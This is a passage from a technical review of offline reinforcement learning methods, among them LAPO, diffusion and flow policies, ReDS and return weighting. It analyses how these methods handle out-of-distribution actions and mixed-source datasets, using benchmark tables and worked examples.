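LAPO keeps the bounded latent policy but trains the autoencoder on weighted data. Chen and colleagues multiply each recorded action's term in the objective by a weight ω that is larger for actions with higher advantage:

ω(s,a) × ( E_{z∼q}[ln p(a|s,z)] − β D_KL(q(z|s,a) || N(0,1)) ).

The constant β balances the two terms. PLAS fits its decoder once and freezes it, while LAPO keeps updating its decoder throughout training. Each LAPO iteration first updates the encoder and decoder with the current weights. It then updates the Q-function, using the latent policy and the decoder to choose the next action. Finally, it recomputes the advantages and weights and improves the latent policy.

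Weighting moves good actions into the part of the latent space that the policy can reach. In the one-dimensional example, a mode at the upper end with 1% of the data starts at z = 2.33, beyond PLAS's limit. If only that mode contains good actions, LAPO's fixed weights of 0.9 and 0.1 raise its share to 8.3%, so it starts at z = 1.38, within a limit of 2. This helps with relabelled data, where few of the recorded actions may serve the new task.

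LAPO's drawback is that its decoder depends on the critic. If the critic undervalues a good action, the decoder gradually produces it less often, and the latent policy may no longer be able to choose it. PLAS does not have this problem because its decoder is fixed before the critic starts training. Weighting also does not solve the gap problem when both sides of the obstacle are equally good, because the decoder must still represent both.

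### The twelve tasks

Chen and colleagues assembled 12 heterogeneous datasets of three kinds. For the first kind, they trained separate Walker2d policies to run forward, run backward and jump, then pooled the data from all three training runs. They relabelled the pool once for each task, producing three datasets in which a third of the data came from training on the target task. The second kind came from six D4RL mazes, where controllers had moved a ball (in three mazes) or a four-legged robot (in the other three) between random points. The reward was 1 near the test goal and 0 elsewhere. The third kind consisted of three kitchen datasets of people operating a robot arm. Some of these datasets contained few or no complete solutions.

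They also used nine single-source datasets, with random, medium and expert data for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. They trained each method for a million steps with three random seeds and reported normalised scores. LAPO had the best score on nine of the 12 mixed-source tasks and four of the nine single-source ones.

| Task | AWAC | AWAC mixture | PLAS | IQL | CQL | LAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
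| Walker2d mix, forward | 71.89 | 78.09 | 22.91 | 28.25 | 102.75 | 74.17 |
| Walker2d mix, backward | −7.95 | 71.33 | −27.58 | −46.25 | 66.64 | 99.22 |
| Walker2d mix, jump | 51.08 | 28.01 | 0.56 | −46.41 | 37.28 | 43.20 |
| Ball maze, medium | 31.40 | 46.53 | 5.19 | 33.26 | 12.25 | 142.75 |
| Ball maze, large | 43.85 | 9.04 | 45.80 | 64.30 | 7.00 | 200.56 |
| Robot maze, medium | 0.33 | 0.00 | 8.67 | 73.00 | 1.00 | 85.67 |
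| Kitchen, complete | 3.83 | 1.08 | 38.08 | 66.67 | 4.67 | 53.17 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 0.00 | 3.92 | 29.92 | 49.92 | 1.86 | 62.42 |

Chen and colleagues report that LAPO improves on the next best method by an average of 49% on the heterogeneous datasets and 8% on the others. Both figures match the mean of LAPO's percentage gain or loss against the best competitor on each task, so they are sensitive to a few large values. LAPO scored about three times as much as the next best method on the medium and large ball mazes, and its average gain on the other ten heterogeneous tasks is about 17%. The 8% depends on one dataset, Hopper random, where LAPO scored 23.46 and the next best method 8.33. Without that dataset, LAPO is on average 14% behind the best competitor, mostly because of a very low score on Walker2d random.

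Comparing LAPO with a different competitor on every task is also a demanding test, because no other method did well on all three kinds of data. LAPO averages about 91 over the 12 tasks, while the next-highest average, IQL's, is about 35.

### Whether fewer out-of-distribution actions explain the gains

Chen and colleagues say earlier advantage-weighted methods do poorly on mixed data because their Gaussian policies sample OOD actions. The best evidence for this comes from the backward-running task, where replacing AWAC's single Gaussian with a mixture raised the score from −7.95 to 71.33, closing about three quarters of the gap to LAPO's 99.22. The two versions of AWAC differ only in the policy class, so representing several modes clearly helped here.

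The other tasks do not show a consistent benefit. The mixture did better than the single Gaussian on five of the 12 tasks, though by less than four points on two of them. It did worse on six, and both scored zero on the remaining one. On the jumping task, the single Gaussian scored 51.08, LAPO 43.20 and the mixture 28.01. If averaging were the main difficulty on every task, a mixture should have helped more often, unless it was hard to train. CQL also uses a Gaussian policy, yet it had the best score on the forward-running task.

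Low scores can also come from following the wrong source. Plain imitation scored −84.56 on the backward task. A walker that takes meaningless actions should soon fall and score near zero, as a random policy does. A score this low probably means that the walker ran forward, taking actions that are in the data but belong to another task. The three running and jumping policies may also conflict at fewer states than one would expect from pooled data, because a moving walker's speed and direction indicate which policy produced the data.

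An ablation suggests a different explanation for the maze results. Chen and colleagues removed the latent policy and drew z from the prior instead, leaving only the advantage-weighted decoder. This made little difference on the backward task and Walker2d medium, but the full method did much better on the medium ball maze and the medium robot maze. The largest gains in the benchmark therefore depend on searching the latent space for good actions. PLAS also searches the latent space but did poorly on these mazes, so the combination of searching and weighting seems to matter. The maze results are weaker evidence about Gaussian averaging, since the version without the latent policy has the same flexible decoder.

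A second ablation removed the limit on z, and performance fell considerably on all four tasks tested. Chen and colleagues conclude that the decoder produces in-distribution actions only if z is close to values drawn from the prior. The result shows that the limit is necessary, but not that it always keeps the decoder's actions in the support of the data. None of the benchmark tables reports how often any method's actions were out of distribution.

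The maze scores have also been hard to reproduce. Qing and colleagues list LAPO at 43.2 on the medium ball maze and 69.7 on the large one, against the original 142.75 and 200.56. On the smallest robot maze, they list 0.0 instead of 91.33. They say they took the baselines' best published results, which does not explain the difference. The dataset versions or settings may have differed. If their scores are used for all six mazes, the 49% gain becomes a loss of about 13%. They were promoting a competing method, A2PO, but the discrepancy affects the two tasks that contribute most to the headline figure.

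Qing and colleagues also pooled equal amounts of random, medium and expert data for the three locomotion robots. On medium-expert data LAPO nearly matched A2PO, and they conclude that conflicts between sources are rare in such data. Adding random data was much more harmful. On Hopper, LAPO's score fell from 51.6 on medium data to 4.2 on a mixture of medium and random data. A more plausible explanation for this drop than OOD actions is that the weights did not separate good actions from bad ones. OOD actions are an unlikely cause because random actions cover much of the action range.

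A2PO gives the autoencoder and the policy each action's estimated advantage as an extra input, instead of using it as a weight. The model can then learn from all the data, and at test time A2PO sets this input to its maximum so that the policy produces high-advantage actions. On the nine pools containing random data, A2PO averaged 89.0 over five seeds, compared with 42.2 for LAPO. When Qing and colleagues also fixed the input at its maximum during training, performance fell, especially on these pools. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from distinguishing good data from bad.

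### When leaving the support helps

PLAS has an optional network that adds a small correction to each decoded action, and it can take the policy outside the data. The correction is at most ε in each action dimension, where actions range from −1 to 1. Zhou and colleagues measured normalised scores for several values of ε:

| Largest correction (ε) | Hopper medium | Walker2d medium | HalfCheetah medium | Hopper random | HalfCheetah random |
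|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 44.6 | 39.3 | 10.5 | 25.8 |
| 0.05 | 35.5 | 64.8 | 41.3 | 11.1 | 25.7 |
| 0.1 | 17.5 | 66.9 | 42.2 | 11.6 | 27.4 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 62.1 | 42.2 | 12.2 | 27.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 39.2 | 40.4 | 13.3 | 28.3 |

On Hopper medium, a small correction helped slightly and a large one ruined the policy. On Walker2d medium, even a correction of up to 0.2 was much better than none. Zhou and colleagues conclude that OOD actions can help when the critic generalises well, which is more likely in smooth environments with limited data.

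The gains on random data are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Random data has broad support, so a corrected action may still be inside it, and the correction may only restore actions that the decoder failed to reproduce. The medium datasets are a better test because their actions are more concentrated. But the policy that produced them was noisy, so corrections of 0.05 or 0.1 may often stay within the recorded range too.

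Separated modes limit how large a correction can safely be. With the rescaled intervals [−1, −0.5] and [0.5, 1], a correction of 0.5 can move an action from the edge of one interval to the middle of the gap, while a correction of 0.1 cannot. Zhou and colleagues report that the correction usually did not help on medium-expert data or training histories, but the scores varied. With the best setting of ε, the correction raised Hopper's score on its training history from 27.9 to 51.9 but lowered Walker2d's from 30.2 to 14.3. On medium-expert data, the changes ranged from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 7.6. These scores are averages over only three seeds, and the robots may also differ in how much error they tolerate before they fall.

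### Plots of the actions that policies take

Plotting a policy's actions might show more directly whether they fall outside the data. Chen and Chen (2025), in *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained BCQ, TD3+BC and their own method, MCRQ, on two HalfCheetah datasets. MCRQ changes the critic of TD3+BC, mainly by lowering the Bellman target when the policy's action is far from the recorded one. Chen and Chen ran each policy to collect 51,200 actions, drew the same number from the dataset and plotted both in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar points close together.

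On random data, nearly all of BCQ's actions and most of TD3+BC's fell outside the recorded actions, while MCRQ's were closer to them. On the training history, all three methods' actions overlapped well with the data. The random dataset came from a single kind of behaviour, whereas the training history mixed many versions of a policy. As far as such plots can show, then, a policy can leave the data even when sources are not pooled, and pooling them does not always make it do so.

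The plots combine actions from all states, which hides the error that conflicting sources cause. In the driving example, cars steer straight ahead on most of the road, so a policy that steers straight into the obstacle would appear to take a familiar action. Conversely, actions that look unusual may be normal in the states where the trained policies take them, because these policies visit different states from those in the dataset. t-SNE also does not preserve distances reliably, so a gap in the plot need not correspond to a gap between actions.

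Chen and Chen also estimated the KL divergence between each policy and the behaviour policy. On the random data it was 12.48 for BCQ, 6.78 for TD3+BC, 2.10 for MCRQ and 0.56 for CQL. BCQ had the largest divergence and was among the worst of the 12 methods they compared. But CQL, whose policy was closest to the data, scored only 0.55 on a scale from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best, while MCRQ scored 1. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, BCQ's divergence was 0.77, compared with 0.03 for the other four methods, yet BCQ tied with MCRQ for the highest score.

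## Diffusion and flow policies

PLAS turns a latent value into an action with a single pass through a decoder, and a smooth decoder must cross the gap between two modes somewhere. Diffusion and flow policies also start from noise, but they run a network several times to turn it gradually into an action. Repeated steps can separate modes much more sharply than a single pass, so such a policy can imitate conflicting sources while almost never acting between them. But imitation alone does not improve on the data, so the algorithm must still shift the policy towards high-value actions, and this shift can lead it to out-of-distribution actions again.

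### How small steps separate two modes

Flow matching trains a network to output a velocity v(t,s,x), the direction and speed at which a point x should move at time t in state s. For each training example, the algorithm takes a recorded action a, draws noise z from a standard normal distribution and picks a time t between 0 and 1. It places a point on the line from z to a, x = (1 − t)z + ta, and trains the network by squared error to output a − z. To act, the policy draws fresh noise and follows the velocity from t = 0 to t = 1, typically in about ten steps.

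A diffusion policy trains a network to predict the noise that has been added to recorded actions. To generate an action, the policy starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each step.

Squared error normally leads to averaging, and it does so here too. *MARS Policy* (2026) points out that the network averages the velocities, and that flow matching can represent several modes only because it starts from random noise. A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose half the recorded actions are −1.5 and half are 1.5. The best possible velocity is

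v(t,x) = (m(t,x) − x)/(1 − t), with m(t,x) = 1.5 tanh(1.5tx/(1 − t)²).

Here m is the average recorded action among the lines that pass through x at time t. At t = 0 it is zero everywhere, so the first step is always towards the gap at 0. A policy that took only one step would output 0 whatever the noise and hit the obstacle every time. As t increases, most lines through points to the right of zero are ones that end at 1.5, so m moves towards 1.5 there and towards −1.5 on the left.

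| Number of steps | Actions between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 41% |
| 5 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.0006% |

These figures assume a perfectly learned velocity. The limit on smooth decoders still applies, but to the steepness of all the steps multiplied together. With ten steps, a small difference in noise near zero grows by a factor of about 150,000, although no single step multiplies it by much more than 200. A real network that learns a smoother velocity will produce more actions in the gap.

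### Diffusion Q-learning on a four-mode bandit

*Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hunt and Zhou, 2022) tested this on a bandit, a problem with a single state and no later consequences. The dataset has 10,000 two-dimensional actions in four equal clusters, centred 0.8 above, below, left and right of the origin, each with a standard deviation of 0.05.

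They first compared how well different models imitate these data. A diffusion model with 50 steps recovered all four clusters. A Gaussian covered them with one broad hump, as expected from moment matching. The best Gaussian is centred on the origin with a standard deviation of 0.57 in each direction, so about 95% of its samples lie more than three cluster widths from every cluster centre. A variational autoencoder of the kind used in PLAS found the four clusters but put high density between them, and with some random seeds it missed a cluster. A squashed Gaussian trained with the MMD also failed to match the data.

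Wang and colleagues then gave each cluster a different average reward, with the bottom one best, and trained full offline algorithms. Their method, Diffusion Q-learning, minimises

(diffusion loss on the recorded actions) − α E[Q(s,a)], with a drawn from the policy.

The gradient of Q passes back through every denoising step. This method converged on the bottom cluster, but TD3+BC did not reach it. BCQ settled mostly on the four diagonal corners, where its autoencoder had wrongly placed density, and BEAR's actions looked random.

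The bandit shows how an inaccurate model of the data can misdirect a policy constraint, but it has no next state, so it doesn't test the effect on Bellman backups. The constraint in Diffusion Q-learning is also soft, so a large enough error in Q can outweigh the diffusion loss. In the bandit, a few of its actions fell near regions without data when it used two denoising steps, but they stayed within the clusters when it used 50. On D4RL, Wang and colleagues used five steps to limit computation.

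Modelling actions accurately does not help in a state unlike any in the dataset. *Diffusion Policies for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats this as a separate problem and adds a state-reconstruction loss to Diffusion Q-learning.

### Resampling candidates: the two-way car

*Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling* introduces SfBC ("selecting from behavior candidates"), which trains a diffusion model purely by imitation instead of pushing it towards high Q-values. At test time, SfBC draws 32 candidate actions from the model and executes the one with the highest Q-value.

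The paper's motivation is that weighted regression still selects unseen actions when a Gaussian averages two peaks. The usual remedy, a richer policy class, is difficult because weighted regression needs the exact density of the policy. SfBC avoids this by never fitting the improved policy. (Later methods also get round it, by putting the weights on the diffusion or flow loss.)

The paper tests the argument with a car that starts midway between two endpoints and gets the same reward for reaching either one in time. The action is a throttle between −1 and 1, so the best choice is always full throttle in one direction. In the first dataset, about half the trajectories end on each side. The second dataset leaves out those that end on the left.

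| Method | Data reaching both ends | Data reaching one end |
|---|---|---|
| SfBC | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| BCQ | 88.0 | 100.0 |
| CQL | 42.3 | 100.0 |
| IQL | 15.7 | 100.0 |
| AWR | 0.0 | 96.3 |

This is direct evidence that conflict between good strategies causes failure, because every method solves the task once the left-hand trajectories are removed, even with about half as much data. But the test does not measure how many actions are out of distribution. The dataset is varied and may well include gentle throttle, in which case the averaged action is in the data but too slow. IQL also used settings meant for locomotion, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

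Like BCQ, SfBC can miss rare actions. With 32 candidates, it has a 95% chance of drawing at least one from a mode that holds 9% of the data, and a 28% chance if the mode holds 1%. More candidates would raise these chances, but would also make it more likely that SfBC selects an action whose value the critic overestimates.

On the locomotion tasks, SfBC executes the average of the four highest-valued candidate actions, because this made the results more stable. If some of those actions steered left around an obstacle and others steered right, their average would hit it. Averaging can work only where the best candidates are close together, so the more stable results suggest that separated, equally good modes are uncommon in those datasets.

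### Following the Q-gradient with a one-step policy

Park, Li and Levine (2025), in *Flow Q-Learning*, also train a flow policy μ_θ only by imitation. They then train a second network, μ_ω(s,z), which turns noise into an action in a single pass. It maximises

Q(s, μ_ω(s,z)) − α ‖μ_ω(s,z) − μ_θ(s,z)‖².

This avoids sending the gradient of Q back through ten flow steps, which Park and colleagues say takes a lot of computation and is often unstable. The resulting algorithm, FQL, chooses an action in one pass.

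The penalty looks like TD3+BC's, but it has a different target. In one dimension, setting the derivative to zero gives

a = μ_θ(s,z) + Q'(a)/(2α).

TD3+BC pulls the policy towards the mean recorded action, which may lie in a gap in the data. FQL pulls it towards the action that the flow policy produces for the same noise, which usually lies on one side of the gap or the other. This removes the pull towards the average, but the term that maximizes Q can still move the action past the edge of the data wherever Q keeps rising.

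Park and colleagues show that their penalty is an upper bound on the squared Wasserstein distance between the two policies. *ReFORM* proves that no positive limit on this distance can guarantee that a policy stays in the support. For example, if a policy moves 1% of its probability one unit into a gap in the support, the squared distance is at most 0.01.

The single pass also brings back the smoothness problem. Where the flow policy maps neighbouring noise values to opposite sides of a gap between modes, the one-step network's output has to jump across it, and training by squared error tends to smooth out the jump. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that one-step methods may be less able to represent several modes when the target distribution is widely spread.

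### Steering the noise inside a ball

ReFORM, published in February 2026, leaves the imitation policy unchanged and learns which noise to feed it. PLAS chooses its latent values similarly. DSRL, a 2025 method by Wagenmaker and colleagues, steers the noise of a diffusion policy but limits the noise's size with a bound that researchers tune for each environment. ReFORM instead trains its imitation flow on noise drawn uniformly from a ball and uses the ball's edge as the limit, since the flow was never trained on noise from outside it.

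A second flow generates the noise, and it can have several modes of its own. To keep it inside the ball, ReFORM corrects any step that would cross the edge. Suppose a step takes the noise from z to a point ẑ outside the ball, and let n be the unit vector from the centre towards ẑ. ReFORM subtracts the part of the step that points along n, which leaves the noise at

⟨z,n⟩ n,

where ⟨z,n⟩ is the length of z measured along n. This length cannot exceed that of z itself, so the corrected point is inside the ball whenever z was. The noise generator can therefore maximise Q without any penalty for distance from the data.

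Every action therefore lies in the support of the imitation flow, which may differ from the support of the data. ReFORM inherits any out-of-distribution actions of the imitation model, as the paper acknowledges. If the flow produces actions on both sides of the obstacle, it must also produce some in the gap between them, because it is continuous, like PLAS's decoder. As in PLAS, the search for high Q-values could find these actions. The implementation also uses a one-step copy of the imitation flow to reduce the computation needed for gradients, and the theorem does not cover errors in the copy.

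In a two-dimensional example with high values in two opposite corners, ReFORM's actions reached both corners and stayed within the imitation policy's estimated support. DSRL's actions reached only one corner, and FQL produced actions outside the support. In ablations, a version with unbounded Gaussian noise learned nothing, and replacing the noise flow with a single-peaked generator lowered the scores.

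The main experiments use OGBench, a newer set of robot navigation and manipulation tasks that are generally harder than D4RL's. They cover five tasks in each of four environments, with two datasets per task. The "clean" data come from an expert policy and the "noisy" data from a very poor one. Each result averages three training runs with 32 test episodes each. The paper rescales returns so that the lowest and highest among the compared algorithms become 0 and 100, which means its scores can't be compared with D4RL scores. The averages below are from the paper's table of individual tasks.

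| Method | Clean data, 20 tasks | Noisy data, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ReFORM | 83 | 78 |
| DSRL | 70 | 36 |
| FQL, penalty tuned on clean data | 66 | 33 |
| FQL, penalty ten times weaker | 26 | 70 |

ReFORM used nearly the same settings everywhere, which helps when nobody can test a policy before deploying it. The comparison on noisy data is less fair to the baselines, because the paper reused their clean-data settings. Weakening FQL's penalty cut ReFORM's lead on noisy data from 45 points to 8. That version of FQL beat ReFORM in one of the four noisy environments, and DSRL beat ReFORM in another. On D4RL's six robot mazes, FQL with its tuned penalty averaged 84 and ReFORM averaged 81.

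ReFORM takes about 80 minutes per million training steps, twice as long as FQL, though tuning FQL requires several runs. According to the paper, ReFORM also learns more slowly from expert data, since nothing pulls it towards the expert's most common actions.

### Sources of the higher scores

If diffusion helps by representing conflicting actions, it should help most on pooled data. The SfBC paper provides a test by replacing the diffusion model with a Gaussian or a variational autoencoder. It also removes a planning step from the critic's training. With planning, the target at each recorded step continues with the higher of the remaining recorded return and the critic's estimate. The table averages the paper's D4RL scores by type of data.

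| Data | Diffusion | Autoencoder | Gaussian | Diffusion, no planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (one policy) | 60.3 | 62.7 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| Medium-replay (training history) | 62.8 | 54.4 | 56.6 | 52.9 |
| Medium-expert (two policies) | 103.7 | 95.5 | 86.2 | 103.3 |
| Robot mazes | 74.2 | 59.7 | 69.4 | 43.3 |

The locomotion results fit the prediction. Diffusion does no better than a Gaussian on data from one policy but leads by 17 points on data from two. Most of that lead comes from Walker2d, where the Gaussian scored 71.5 and diffusion 109.8. In the mazes, the critic matters much more than the policy class. Removing the planning step lowers the score by 31 points, while replacing diffusion with a Gaussian lowers it by five. The three models also had different network architectures, so the policy class may not account for the whole difference.

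Diffusion Q-learning's scores do not follow this pattern. Its average lead over TD3+BC is 12 points on medium data, 19 on training histories and 6 on medium-expert data. TD3+BC already averages nearly 100 on the medium-expert datasets, which leaves little room for improvement, but that does not explain the gain on medium data, which comes from a single policy. Wang and colleagues suggest that even one partly trained policy can produce a distribution that is hard to model. They took the baseline scores from earlier publications, so the networks and training lengths may differ between methods.

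In their ablation, the benefit of diffusion depended on how the algorithm used the critic. On the three medium-expert datasets, replacing BCQ's autoencoder with a diffusion model raised the average score only from 105.1 to 106.0. When the Q-gradient could move the policy freely, the same change raised the average from 76.6 to 106.9. BCQ limits how far an action may move from the model's proposal, which may reduce the effect of the autoencoder's weaknesses.

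In *Flow Q-Learning*, Park and colleagues compared Gaussian, diffusion and flow methods more broadly, on 73 tasks. They tuned each method separately and, unless stated otherwise, gave them all the same network size. The averages below cover the 50 OGBench tasks that use state measurements instead of images, with eight training runs per task.

| Policy class | Method of raising return | Average success (%) |
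|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (IQL) | weighted regression | 23 |
| Gaussian (ReBRAC) | Q-gradient | 31 |
| Diffusion (IDQL) | resampling | 23 |
| Flow (FAWAC) | weighted regression | 16 |
| Flow (FBRAC) | Q-gradient through all steps | 29 |
| Flow (IFQL) | resampling | 30 |
| Flow (FQL) | Q-gradient on a one-step policy | 44 |

A flow policy alone is not enough to beat ReBRAC, a refined version of TD3+BC. All four flow methods can represent several modes, but their average scores range from 16 to 44. FAWAC, FBRAC and FQL share the same architecture and implementation, so their differences come from how they use the critic. FQL's lead over ReBRAC suggests that a flexible policy helps when it is combined with an effective way of raising return.

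Park and colleagues associate that lead with manipulation tasks, whose data have many modes. But the lead averages about 10 points on manipulation tasks and 16 on locomotion tasks, where it comes mainly from two environments. On D4RL's robotic-hand tasks, ReBRAC scored 59 and FQL 52. Park and colleagues do not claim that flow policies are better than diffusion policies, and they credit FQL's results mainly to its one-step training.

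More computation at test time helps some methods up to a point. SfBC's average locomotion score was 2.3 with five diffusion steps, 72.9 with ten, 75.6 with fifteen and 74.4 with twenty-five. Its model needs enough steps to turn noise into a sensible action. FQL uses only one pass per action and still did better than the resampling methods, so its gains cannot come from extra computation at test time. Larger networks can also raise scores without a new policy class, and scaled-up Gaussian policies have matched diffusion policies on D4RL.

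Extra computation can also improve the critic. Nahim and colleagues describe floq, a 2025 method that computes Q-values with a flow and becomes more accurate with more steps. A better critic could raise returns even if the policy had only one mode.

None of these benchmark comparisons measures how often a policy chooses actions that fall between modes. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) studies imitation learning, where no critic confounds the comparison. It questions how far flow and diffusion policies learn more than one mode on popular robot benchmarks, including ones that researchers had presented as tests of that ability.

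## Datasets whose variety differs from state to state

Even a policy that can represent every mode needs a limit on how far it may move from the data, and most algorithms set that limit with one number for all states. Pooled data often need different limits in different states. At a red light nearly every driver stops, but when merging onto a motorway some drivers are quick and safe while others hesitate or merge dangerously. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets*, call such data heteroskedastic, a statistical term for data whose spread varies. A limit tight enough for the red light may force the policy to copy bad merging, while one loose enough to avoid this may let the policy do something at the light that no driver did.

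### Why one constraint strength cannot suit two states

Singh and colleagues built a maze of narrow hallways and wide rooms. In the hallways, the recorded moves always lead toward the goal, and a wrong move can hit a wall. In the rooms, 80% of the recorded moves lead away from the goal and the other 20% are spread over the remaining directions, so the right move makes up about 5% of the data there.

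A two-state version shows the difficulty. Under a reverse-KL penalty of strength λ, the best policy is proportional to π_β(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/λ), as derived earlier. In the hallway, suppose the model of the data gives 0.1% probability to a move that nobody made, and the critic overestimates that move so that it looks better than the recorded one by 5. In the room, suppose the right move really is better than the others by 2, and the critic has this right. The policy's probabilities are then

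unseen move in the hallway: 0.001 e^{5/λ} / (0.999 + 0.001 e^{5/λ})

right move in the room: 0.05 e^{2/λ} / (0.95 + 0.05 e^{2/λ})

| Strength λ | Unseen move in the hallway | Right move in the room |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 99.7% | 90% |
| 1.0 | 13% | 28% |
| 2.2 | 1.0% | 12% |

Keeping the probability of the unseen move below 1% requires λ above about 2.2, while taking the right move 90% of the time requires λ below 0.39. Using a different λ in each state would meet both requirements. So would a support constraint with a threshold of 1%, which excludes the unseen move and allows the right one.

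The conflict depends on both the critic's error and the imperfect model of the data. If the model gave the unseen move zero probability, the policy would not choose it at any λ. If the critic overestimated the move by less than 0.9, a single λ could meet both requirements. Singh and colleagues also note that the problem needs at least two states, because with one state a well-chosen constraint strength is enough.

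In the full maze, the researchers tuned advantage-weighted regression and CQL by running the policies in the maze, which a real offline learner could not do. Neither method reached the goal at any constraint strength they tried. With strong constraints, the agent made little progress through the rooms, and with weak ones, it crashed more often in the hallways. Their own method, ReDS, succeeded 80% of the time.

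### The theoretical argument

To measure how unevenly a policy departs from the data, Singh and colleagues define the differential concentrability

C_diff = E[( √(D(s₁)/μ(s₁)) − √(D(s₂)/μ(s₂)) )²],

where s₁ and s₂ are two states drawn independently from those the policy visits, μ(s) is the share of the data at state s, and D(s) = Σ_a π(a|s)²/π_β(a|s) − 1 is the divergence that CQL penalises. Take a policy that always makes the right move in the two-state example, and let each state account for half the data and half the policy's visits. D is 0 in the hallway and 19 in the room, so C_diff is 19. If D were 19 in both states, C_diff would be 0, even though the policy would be further from the data on average.

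Their theorem concerns the most that a distribution constraint can improve on the behaviour policy, given a fixed limit on how much return the learned policy may lose. A larger C_diff requires a stronger constraint to stay within that limit, which lowers the maximum improvement even when the constraint's strength is chosen optimally.

The theorem agrees with the two-state calculation, but its proof has a weak step. The proof assumes that the constraint's strength multiplied by the average divergence always grows with the strength. Under a strong constraint, the divergence is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the strength, so the product falls as the strength increases. The theorem also doesn't specify its constants, so nobody can use it to calculate the ceiling for a particular dataset.

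### How ReDS reweights the data

CQL lowers the Q-values of actions the policy takes and raises those of recorded actions. With a separate table entry for each state and action, one round of training subtracts

α[π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1]

from the Bellman target. A bad move that is common in the data therefore gains value whenever the policy takes it less often than the sources did.

ReDS, short for "reweighting distribution constraints to support", trains a second policy ρ to find those moves. It imitates the data with weights exp(−A/τ), the reverse of advantage weighting, so it concentrates on recorded actions with low advantage. ReDS then lowers Q-values under an equal mixture of π and ρ, which changes the subtracted term to

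α[(π(a|s) + ρ(a|s))/(2π_β(a|s)) − 1].

Unseen actions still incur a very large penalty because π_β is in the denominator, while common bad actions no longer gain as much value.

This only partly turns CQL into a support constraint. When α is very large, the penalty must be equal for all actions the policy takes, which gives π = 2π_β − ρ wherever that difference is positive. If ρ contains only bad moves, the share of the right move in the room rises only from 5% to 10%. The policy can drop the bad moves completely only if good ones make up at least half the data at that state. Singh and colleagues call the equal mixture arbitrary, and giving ρ more weight would loosen the constraint further.

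### Tests on uneven data

For their main test, Singh and colleagues modified D4RL's robot mazes. The "noisy" datasets contain random noise whose size depends on the robot's location. In the "biased" datasets, the actions are also shifted strongly in a direction that changes with location. To measure unevenness, they computed the standard deviation across states of the divergence between a CQL policy and the data. It was 18 for the noisy data, 9 for the biased data and 2 for the original D4RL mazes.

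| Dataset | CQL | IQL | ReDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, noisy | 55 | 44 | 73 |
| Medium maze, biased | 73 | 48 | 74 |
| Large maze, noisy | 42 | 39 | 53 |
| Large maze, biased | 50 | 41 | 45 |

ReDS scored 11 to 18 points higher than CQL on the noisy data but had no overall advantage on the biased data. BEAR and EDAC, which Singh and colleagues count as support-constraint methods, failed almost completely. Each score is the average of three training runs, and Singh and colleagues chose the best checkpoint for every method by testing checkpoints in the simulator. They also kept the settings that each method used on the original mazes. ReDS halves the penalty on the policy's own actions, so some of its gain may come from a weaker constraint that CQL could also have used. The hallway-and-room maze is better evidence on this point because CQL failed there at every constraint strength.

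The pattern was similar on simulated robot arms that work from camera images. Scripted controllers grasped objects fairly consistently but put them in the wrong place most of the time. ReDS raised success from 6.5% to 15.1% on a pick-and-place task and from 6.1% to 23.1% on the harder of two sorting tasks. On the easier sorting task, where the data were much less uneven, both methods succeeded about 31% of the time.

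Singh and colleagues also pooled data from two or five policies in each of ten Atari games, taking the early part of each game from a skilled policy and the later parts from weaker, more random ones. ReDS again did better than CQL overall. Because the policies mostly cover different states, the data is uneven across states but contains little conflict within any one state. The noise added in the mazes likewise widens the distribution of actions without splitting it into separate peaks. These experiments test whether a policy can ignore common bad actions more than they test whether it avoids actions that lie between two good ones.

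Singh and colleagues argue that the policies behind the standard benchmarks vary their actions about equally in every state, so a single constraint strength suits all states. This may explain why Wu and colleagues found little difference between well-tuned distance measures. However, ReDS also outscored CQL on six standard D4RL locomotion datasets, by 550 to 524 in total, so uneven data cannot account for all of its advantage.

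### When only a few trajectories are good

Data can also be uneven across trajectories. Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) study datasets with many poor trajectories and a few good ones in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*. An algorithm that stays close to such data mostly follows poor behaviour.

They measure the room for improvement by the positive-sided variance of the returns, E[max(G − average G, 0)²], which counts only trajectories that did better than average. If a share p of the trajectories come from an expert with return 1 and the rest from a novice with return 0, this variance is p(1−p)². It is largest when a third of the trajectories come from the expert, and zero when all or none do.

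Their remedy, return weighting, changes how often the learning algorithm sees each trajectory but not the algorithm itself. It rescales the returns G_i to run from 0 to 1, then samples trajectory i with probability proportional to exp(G_i/α). With 5% expert trajectories and α = 0.2, an expert trajectory gets about 148 times the weight of a novice one, and the expert share of the samples rises to 89%. In the mixture formula for pooled data, this raises the expert's weight p(i|s) at every state the expert visits.

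Return weighting can therefore reduce conflicts between a good source and a bad one, but not always by enough. In the two-interval example, most of a Gaussian's samples are still OOD even when one interval has 90% of the weight. Equally good sources keep equal weights, so the policy can still average their actions. The method also gives each trajectory a single weight, so a useful stretch of a failed run gets a low weight.

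Hong and colleagues prove that the weighting raises the average return of the implied behaviour policy if the environment is deterministic. In a stochastic environment, it can favour lucky trajectories, as AWR's weights can. Suppose a risky action returns 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, while a safe action always returns 0.5. At α = 0.2, the risky action's trajectories get an average weight of 15.7 and the safe action's get 12.2, although the risky action's expected return is only 0.1. The method's advantage-weighted version subtracts the return expected from each starting state, which corrects for lucky starting states but not for luck later in the trajectory.

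Across 62 D4RL datasets, both versions substantially improved CQL, IQL, TD3+BC and plain imitation on mixed data with sparse rewards. On ordinary datasets, they did at least as well as uniform sampling. They also improved results in some stochastic environments that the proof does not cover.

### Four kinds of constraint

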